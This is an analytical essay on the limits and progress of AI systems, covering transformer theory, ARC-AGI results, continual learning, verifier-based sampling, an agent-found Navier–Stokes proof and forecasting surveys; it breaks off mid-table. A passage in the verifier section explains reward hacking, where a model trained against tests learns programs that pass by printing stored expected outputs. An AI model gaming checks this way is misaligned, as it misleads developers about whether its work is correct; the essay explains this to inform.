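A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input adds parallel calculations but no sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a circuit of fixed depth can therefore compute anything a transformer computes in one pass.

Suppose a model is given a list of *n* shuffles of five cups in a row and has to say where every cup ends up. No transformer can solve this in one pass for lists of every length, unless two classes of circuit that most theorists consider different are really the same.

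Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, each step depends only on the last order and the next shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only as the logarithm of the length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the cup problem. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

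The theorem explains fewer real failures than it may seem to. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 shuffles need only ten rounds and a million need twenty. Liu and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that the number of layers needs to grow only as the logarithm of the list's length. A network with dozens of layers could in principle handle any list a person would type. If it fails on ten shuffles, that is probably because training did not find this method. Written steps probably help mainly because each one is simple and common in the training data.

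Models can also learn to write such steps without changing their architecture. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3's base model and rewarding it for correct final answers. The model's score on a US school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% as it learned to reason at length. So the single-pass limit was architectural, but developers got around it by changing how they trained and ran the same architecture.

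### ARC as a running test

The ARC Prize foundation now runs ARC as a series of tests. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of coloured-grid puzzles as the original test, but harder ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle with no training. That does not mean a typical person would solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a set of possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores systems on action efficiency, which compares the number of moves they need to solve a game they have never seen with the number people need. To get full marks, a system must finish every level in no more moves than the human baseline.

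The table combines results from ARC Prize's leaderboard with scores from three other sources. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports the 3% for o3, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch score for ARC-AGI-3, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
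|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | – | 0.51% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 81.2%.

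These results fit poorly with the architectural view. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* presented the persistent difficulty of ARC tasks as what its analysis predicted, but by June Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. But its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that, on the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

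### Are memory and code the missing parts?

Critics reply that the networks did not do this alone. The Decoder, a news site, explains that the standard setup keeps the notes a model chooses to write but discards the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score by at least 35 points at every level of reasoning effort, without changing the model's parameters. Extra effort made little difference in the adapted setup, where scores ranged from 96.7% with no reasoning effort to 99.9%.

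Code can make an even larger difference. Zeng and colleagues built software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this software and 95.35% with it. The second score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran the games that went badly at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Even so, a system that checks an executable model of the world and plans with it is close to what both Lake and LeCun had asked for.

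But software like this helps only if the model can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same two aids, retained reasoning and summaries. The tripled score was still no more than 40%, while GPT-6 Astra got 99.9% with much the same aids in September. The model itself had also improved, since the score on the standard setup, which did not change, rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in those two months.

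Smaller systems also show that neither approach is enough alone. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic solver that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles themselves. It scored 44% on the original ARC but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 contest winner scored 91.25%, far ahead of both. Faisal credits that year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to adapting models during the test.

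Another explanation for the remaining failures, given in *ARC Prize 2025*, is that models still reason well only where their training covered the relevant knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 had been public for over a year when scores passed 90%, and developers can generate any number of similar puzzles. Its results therefore cannot show whether scores rose because of better architecture or better training coverage. ARC-AGI-3 is a somewhat better test because it scores models on games they have not seen, but developers can build practice games too.

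### Marcus's own verdict

Marcus regards recent progress as vindication. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network with symbolic rules, and not because of scaling. His evidence is a leaked 3,167-line file of ordinary code at the agent's centre, with 486 branch points.

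This is weak evidence for such a large claim, because almost any program that runs a language model contains a lot of if-then code. The essay does not compare Claude Code running an old model with the same software running a new one. The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to such a comparison and suggest that both the model and the software matter. Marcus has a better case when an agent writes and runs programs, since the computer then carries out the rules exactly.

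GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. During the games, it wrote notes in its own compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to plan a sequence of moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds and uses symbolic world models. Marcus was right that symbols help with such tasks, but on the standard setup nobody supplied a symbolic component, and the model produced the shorthand as ordinary text. The 2018 paper predicted that researchers would have to build symbol manipulation in. OpenAI has not published Astra's design, so outsiders cannot rule out that it did so. Marcus complains about how little anyone knows of the model's workings.

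Marcus's criticism now focuses on reliability. In the same essay, Marcus treats the robustness of Astra's world models as the key open question, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks and the best results where a computer can check the answer. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, from November, Marcus (2026) acknowledged an argument that reliability is improving but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the investment. This complaint is much narrower than the ten limits of 2018, most of which concerned what networks could do at all.

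### Learning after deployment

Critics now most often cite continual learning as the missing feature. A chatbot's parameters normally stay the same after release, so it does not get better at a job by doing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the teacher can only write better instructions for the next one.

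Developers could keep training a model on what its users tell it, but the new training tends to damage old skills, because the same parameters serve many tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2017 by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>new</sub>(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F*<sub>*i*</sub> (θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*i*,old</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

*F*<sub>*i*</sub> estimates how much the old task depends on parameter *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes parameters that matter to old skills harder to change and leaves the others free. But a model with thousands of skills may have few free parameters left.

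Recent experiments have reduced forgetting in two different ways. Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), used a network with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to each new fact. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the parameters and 71% when they used a common method that trains a small add-on. This solution is architectural, since ordinary transformers have no such slots.

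In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal kept the architecture and changed the training, teaching models new tasks by reinforcement learning or by imitation of correct answers. When both methods reached the same skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot much less of what they could do before. The amount of forgetting depended on how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. Reinforcement learning moves them less because the model practises on answers it already tends to give. These methods have not ended the problem, and in 2026 Lee and colleagues still saw a small model get much worse after further training.

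Models can also learn within a conversation, without changing their parameters. GPT-6 Astra drove the cone course better on its second attempt in the same chat, and the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup works by preserving what the model has found out. Software can also save notes from one session to the next, so fixed parameters are less of a limit in practice than they seem. But notes work better for facts and plans than for skills that are hard to put into words, which is Patel's point about the saxophone.

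The lack of continual learning explains why a system repeats a mistake after someone has corrected it, but not why it made the mistake in the first place. If the system is driving a car, the first mistake may be the one that matters. Continual learning would also make reliability harder to establish, because a car that learned from every journey would keep changing while its developers tested it.

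### Whether a missing part would stop attackers

Marcus listed being easily fooled as one of the ten limits and thought it followed partly from the others. If so, systems that have overcome the others should be hard to fool. But the safeguards on the best chatbots were still vulnerable in 2025, long after language models had learned to use new words and combine familiar ones.

Researchers have directly tested one proposed feature, Geoffrey Hinton's capsule networks, which represent how the parts of an object fit together. Hinton, Sabour and Frosst reported in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018) that capsule networks resisted attacks far better than an ordinary network. Michels and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and fooled capsule networks just as easily as ordinary ones.

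Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail on adversarial images because they behave like weighted sums, which is a property they have rather than a feature they lack. This is the architectural explanation that fits the failures best, and it predicts them across many architectures. But adversarial training has greatly raised robust accuracy without a fundamentally new kind of network, so the architecture alone does not determine how robust a network is.

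KataGo is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a missing part explains the limits, because it already has much of what the critics asked for. It combines a network with tree search, a classical method that tries out sequences of moves, and it plans with the exact rules of Go, which amount to a perfect world model. It still lost to the ring attack. The search can follow only a tiny share of the possible continuations, and it relies on the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search repeats the mistake unless it extends far enough to include the ring's capture. An attacker only has to find a position that the network misjudges and keep the consequences further ahead than the search extends.

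## How checking answers turns average skill into reliable output

KataGo's search lost to the ring attack because it relied on a network that misjudged the position. Search can make an unreliable system dependable when it relies instead on an accurate verifier, a procedure that tells correct answers from wrong ones, such as a proof checker or a test suite. The model produces many candidate answers, the verifier rejects the wrong ones, and the user sees only what passes. This may also explain why progress since 2019 has been uneven, with limits falling fastest where a computer can check the answer.

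### How many attempts it takes

Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, which reaches 99% at 44 attempts. If a verifier that never makes a mistake checks those attempts, the user gets the right answer 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases the user gets no answer, which is usually better than a wrong one.

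Most verifiers let some wrong answers through. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the model is right with probability *p*, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time (*p* = 0.1), and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.01). Then 0.1/0.109, or about 92%, of accepted answers are correct. More attempts don't raise this share, because each accepted answer still has an 8% chance of being wrong. To raise the share to 99.9%, the verifier could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers.

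| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 99% chance of a correct answer | Accepted answers that are correct, if 1% of wrong ones pass | The same, if 0.01% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 44 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 459 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 9% | 91% |

Average skill still matters because the same verifier gives much better results with a better model. Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the correct ones only raises the number of attempts needed from 44 to 90.

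### Problems the model almost never solves

These figures assume that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model solves half of the problems 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average is still 10%, but 44 attempts now solve just under half of the problems instead of 99%.

An imperfect verifier makes this worse, because each new attempt at a problem the model can't solve is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and the system stops at the first accepted answer, 92% of accepted answers are correct when the model gets one attempt per problem. The share falls to 71% with up to 44 attempts and to 48% with no limit.

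Real problems do vary this much in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults that come with tests. An open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults on the first attempt. If every fault had been equally hard, it would have fixed 58% within five attempts and practically all of them within 250. It actually fixed 29.6% within five and 56% within 250, which was still well above the 43% that the best system of the time fixed in one attempt.

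The average success rate in these experiments often followed a formula much like a scaling law:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ *ak*<sup>−*b*</sup>

When most problems are solvable, the left side is close to the share that remain unsolved, so that share falls as a power of the number of attempts. But on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues plotted the results of seven small models on 128 mathematics problems and found exponential curves for individual problems but a power law for the average. The few problems with success rates near zero dominate the average once the model has solved the others.

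They also proved that the power law appears only if the density of problems with success rate *p* is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup> near zero. If a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *b* = 1 and the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so reaching 1% takes 99 attempts and reaching 0.1% takes 999. If every problem had a 50% success rate, the average would be the same, but seven attempts would be enough to reach 1% and ten to reach 0.1%. A smaller *b* means more problems have success rates near zero. At *b* = 0.3, each tenfold cut in failures takes about 2,000 times as many attempts.

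Repeated attempts are also much less useful without a verifier. On competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama 3 model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. When they had to choose one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to rate answers, accuracy improved at most from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

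### When wrong programs pass the tests

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass such tests. They used the ordinary tests of a popular programming benchmark as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine which programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One faulty program did this but also converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

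Weaker models wrote more of these faulty programs. Some of these models were less accurate after unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was after one, because too many of their answers that passed were wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty of *c* to each wrong program that passed. Accepting a program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% when *c* is 4. With *c* at 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they analysed, even when making attempts carried no penalty. The models solved the easy tasks early, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

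These models are old, and newer ones write fewer faulty programs. Most of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling. But the arithmetic applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

### Using the verifier as a teacher

A verifier can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, by giving each attempt a mark of 1 or 0. The quantity that training raises is the expected reward:

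*J* = Σ *P*(*y*) · *r*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) is the mark for that answer. If the verifier is perfect, *J* is the model's success rate on a single attempt. Training to raise *J* can therefore make a model do most of the time what it used to do once in 100 attempts. DeepSeek's base model more than quadrupled its score on a school mathematics competition when its developers rewarded correct final answers.

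The method needs some successes to start from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in a million, that chance is 0.01%, so training almost always has nothing to reinforce. Developers can avoid this by starting with easier problems.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can easily mark millions of attempts. A choice of research direction can't be marked this way because it may take months to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that fields where answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Progress on a fourth measure, a machine-learning programming test called WeirdML V2, did not accelerate, even though a computer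 can score it too. Possible reasons are that the models had no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on, and that there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

The pattern does not show how much is due to checkability and how much to effort, because AI companies also deliberately targeted programming and mathematics. They may have done so partly because answers in these fields are easy to check, but also because programmers pay for the product.

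### The Navier–Stokes proof

Formal proof is the closest thing to a perfect verifier. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a small core program to check every step. Unless that program has a bug, it rejects every wrong proof, so *f* is practically zero. A system can therefore be wrong on almost every attempt and still produce a result that mathematicians trust.

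The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by these equations always stays smooth. Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million dollar* describes this as a yes-or-no question. A mathematician must either prove that the flow always stays smooth or find one case where it doesn't. The official problem has four versions. In A and B, the claim is that the flow stays smooth, and in C and D, that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

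OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved C and D. On September 1, 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. It divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of each problem. The agents could run code and search a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). They showed that solutions to these equations can break down with no outside force.

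OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. It describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, spinning faster until its speed becomes infinite, while its total energy stays finite. Some terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth.

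GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to do the same for the 166-page paper. That assumes 800 hours a page, based on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the first is elapsed time and the second is human labour. But even if the guess is ten times too high, translating the proof by hand would take one person working full time more than six years.

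The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Willison puts the cost of the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems at $15 million, based on GPT-6 Astra's public rate, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. This fits the "millions of dollars" that company executives mentioned, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

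OpenAI says the full translation into Lean came after the agents had found the proof, so during the 88 hours they needed other ways to tell good ideas from bad, rather than simply making attempts until one passed. Rewards from checkable problems may have taught the model to do this, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show it. Lean clearly removed the need to trust the agents. Scientific American wrote that the check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct, even though nobody could have read the 2.7 million messages behind it.

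### Work that needs judgement

If checkability matters this much, models should do worse on work that lacks quick, clear feedback. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added some tasks of this kind to METR's tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

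Models are improving at this work too. METR rated the evaluations that Claude Opus 5.5 designed "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Faisal notes that the rate of improvement is hard to predict because METR has only a few judgement tasks. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

The results fit the verifier explanation but do not establish it. Designing a useful evaluation may be hard for other reasons, such as needing to know what METR's researchers already have. Scoring arguments would be a better test of the explanation. Developers could collect thousands of expert scores, reward a model for matching them, and test it on new arguments. A lack of feedback would be the likely cause of the gap if this training closed it, but if the gap remained, the model would be missing something that feedback alone does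 not supply.

Not all code is easy to check. One example is the inference software on which, Udinmwen reported, OpenAI's agents mostly failed. A test can confirm that such a program gives the right output, but it may miss a fault that appears only under heavy use.

### What a verifier cannot check

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. In the Navier–Stokes problem, the outside force must be smooth. If the formal version left out that condition, an agent could make the fluid infinitely fast by applying an infinite force, and Lean would accept this worthless proof. Checking the statement and its definitions is still far less work than reading 166 pages of proof. Readers can also misunderstand a correct statement. For example, OpenAI's proof of C does not show that a fluid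 can break down with no outside force, which is a separate claim.

Tests can also become less reliable when a model trains against them. The share *f* is an average over the wrong answers a model gives, but reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes, including one that exploits a gap in the tests. For example, a program that stores the expected outputs and prints them would pass without solving the problem. As training makes such answers more common, the verifier's error rate on the model's actual output can rise far above 1%. Stroebl and colleagues warn of this, though their experiments did not train any models. Such training resembles an adversarial attack in which the model searches for the inputs on which the verifier performs worst. Developers can add hidden tests and human checks, but these have gaps too.

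Retrying also requires that failed attempts do little harm. A program that fails its tests does no harm, and a robot that drops a block can pick it up again. But trying again doesn't repair a glass the robot has broken or undo an agent's payment to the wrong supplier. In these cases, only the success rate for a single attempt matters.

Sometimes a system can test its plans in a simulator and carry out only one that works there. The simulator then serves as the verifier, so a plan that succeeds only because the simulator's physics is inaccurate will pass the check even though it would fail in reality.

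## What forecasters predicted between 2016 and 2022, and which way they erred

In 2016, machine-learning researchers expected AI to improve faster at handling objects than at mathematics. In hindsight, it may seem obvious that progress in mathematics would be faster, because a computer can check a proof, while a robot can't undo breaking a glass.

### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. They asked a random group of 24 to 52 respondents about each of 32 milestones. Respondents gave either the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, or the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than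 a year if it chose to.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the point where the average reached 50% as the median forecast. The table gives nine of these medians, along with outcomes up to 2023 taken from Alexander.

| Milestone | Median, in years from 2016 | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds, a video game | 3.0 | 2019 | Not met by early 2023 |
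| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Not met by early 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 8.2 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | 2024 | Not met by early 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33.0 | 2049 | Not met by early 2023 |
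| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US student mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 | Feasible by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 | 2059 | Mostly met in 2026 |

The researchers expected robots to fold laundry 38 years before AI could do research mathematics. But OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a lab that can do that could surely match the best students in the Putnam competition. The research milestone is less clear-cut because it also requires the system to choose its own theorems, and people had set the problem the agents solved. Even so, both mathematical milestones came decades early. Laundry folding was already overdue in 2023, and Figure's robots, whose tasks included folding towels, still failed 44% of their household trials in 2026.

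Grace (2017) noted that respondents expected only four milestones to take more than ten years under both wordings: the two mathematical ones, writing a bestseller, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document. They rated Angry Birds the easiest milestone, but AI failed to beat the best players, perhaps partly because few labs tried. That explanation is less convincing for laundry, which robot makers have worked on for years. A better explanation is that the respondents specialised in machine learning, not robotics.

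None of the 32 milestones involved an attacker, so the survey can't show whether researchers foresaw that adversarial failures would persist. The milestone closest to testing rare inputs was phone banking, whose description included "many one-off tasks". The median forecast for it was 2024, and AI had not managed it by early 2023.

### How accurate were the dates?

Alexander at first judged the 2016 forecasts "just right", counting six milestones that respondents had predicted too early and six too late.

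*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, is also favourable. It finds that AI had met ten of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when the respondents would have expected about nine. It grades them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

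Here *N* is the number of milestones, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability forecasters gave milestone *i*, and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if AI met it and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0. The researchers scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 when the scorer shuffled their dates among the milestones at random, which suggests they had some idea of which milestones would come first.

That was only one shuffle, and the researchers look worse in a different comparison. Someone who expected AI to meet nine of the 32 milestones, but didn't know which, would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The scoring method rounds the researchers' probabilities down, which may make their forecasts look slightly worse than they were. But they seem to have been much better at predicting how many milestones AI would meet than which ones.

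Alexander's opinion of the forecasts fell after Grace repeated the survey in 2022. The new respondents expected AI to reach World Series of Poker standard in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. Alexander counted nine milestones that had come earlier than the new forecasts and none later. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, although most milestones had no arrival date yet.

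The wording of the questions also made a large difference. In 2016, respondents gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance that AI could write a Top 40 song. When asked instead for the chance that it could do so within ten years, they gave a median of 27.5%. Alexander suspects that many people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as three for an easy task and fifty for a hard one, and would choose the same number whatever year they were asked.

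The forecasts for mathematics did not follow that pattern. Between the two surveys, the Putnam date moved from 2051 to 2027 and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, while laundry slipped from 2021 to 2027. (Alexander uses only one of the two wordings, so these dates differ slightly from the table.) By 2022, researchers expected laundry and the Putnam at about the same time, which was a big improvement on 2016.

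Forecasters in 2019 did not yet have that correction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that included 49 people who had also answered in 2016. Respondents had become more optimistic about AI writing hit songs and a bestselling novel, but also about it assembling LEGO.

### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tested forecasters on adversarial failures as well as ordinary scores. In August 2021, Steinhardt paid the forecasting platform Hypermind to run a contest on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best published score on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. These are their forecasts for 2022:

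| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | High-school competition problems, without multiple choice | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, up to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying small photographs that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

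The participants gave full probability distributions as well as single numbers. The MATH and MMLU results were far above the top of their 90% intervals. The other two results were inside the intervals, though not near the middle.

Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, so participants may have been less sure than they appeared. But Steinhardt had also hired Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, which could draw any distribution. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2026. Other people in the field had low expectations too. The newsletter Import AI (2021) called MATH "unbeatable" in a headline, and someone told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

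The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, attributes the jump to several changes, including extra training on technical documents and written reasoning steps. Taking the most common of many answers added almost 17 points by itself. A forecaster who only extended the trend in model size would have missed much of the jump.

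Of the four forecasts, only the one for CIFAR-10 bears directly on worst-case reliability. It was too optimistic, which is what we would expect if scaling does little for robustness. RobustBench's record did not rise in 2022. Still, this is a single benchmark, and the forecast was less than four points too high. The contest also began a year after GPT-3, so it isn't evidence of what forecasters would have predicted in 2019.

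The forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics. They expected MATH scores to reach 52% by June 2025, but Minerva almost reached that level three years early, and by 2025 the best models scored over 97% on a 500-problem subset. Their robustness forecast was about a year too early, as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 passed the 70.4% they had forecast for 2022 during 2023.

Hypermind's participants had been surprised once, but they underestimated progress again in their forecasts for June 2023. They predicted 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU, and the actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%. Steinhardt noted at the time that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would already score about 74.2% on MMLU. After an hour's discussion with a research group, he predicted 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU, which was much closer overall. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were slightly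 more accurate still.

### What the superforecasters expected

One possible explanation for these errors is that the participants were not very good forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 makes that less likely, because it included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. They and experts in fields such as AI made 169 participants in all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened:

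| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. Early on, they had given a 95% chance that MATH scores in 2024 would stay below 55%, and they raised their forecasts only after Minerva came out.

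Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and the superforecasters thought machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, when the real figure was 0.01 million. As in the 2016 survey, they overestimated physical technology and underestimated how well computers would do mathematics. The comparison is loose, because the cost of hydrogen depends on energy prices and construction as well as technical progress.

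Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, cited in an Open Philanthropy review of Metaculus forecasts, found weak and inconclusive signs that people had expected too much progress. The large underestimates in the tournament all involved tests that language models could take.

### Have forecasts improved since?

Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025, and found their median forecasts much closer to the results:

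| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
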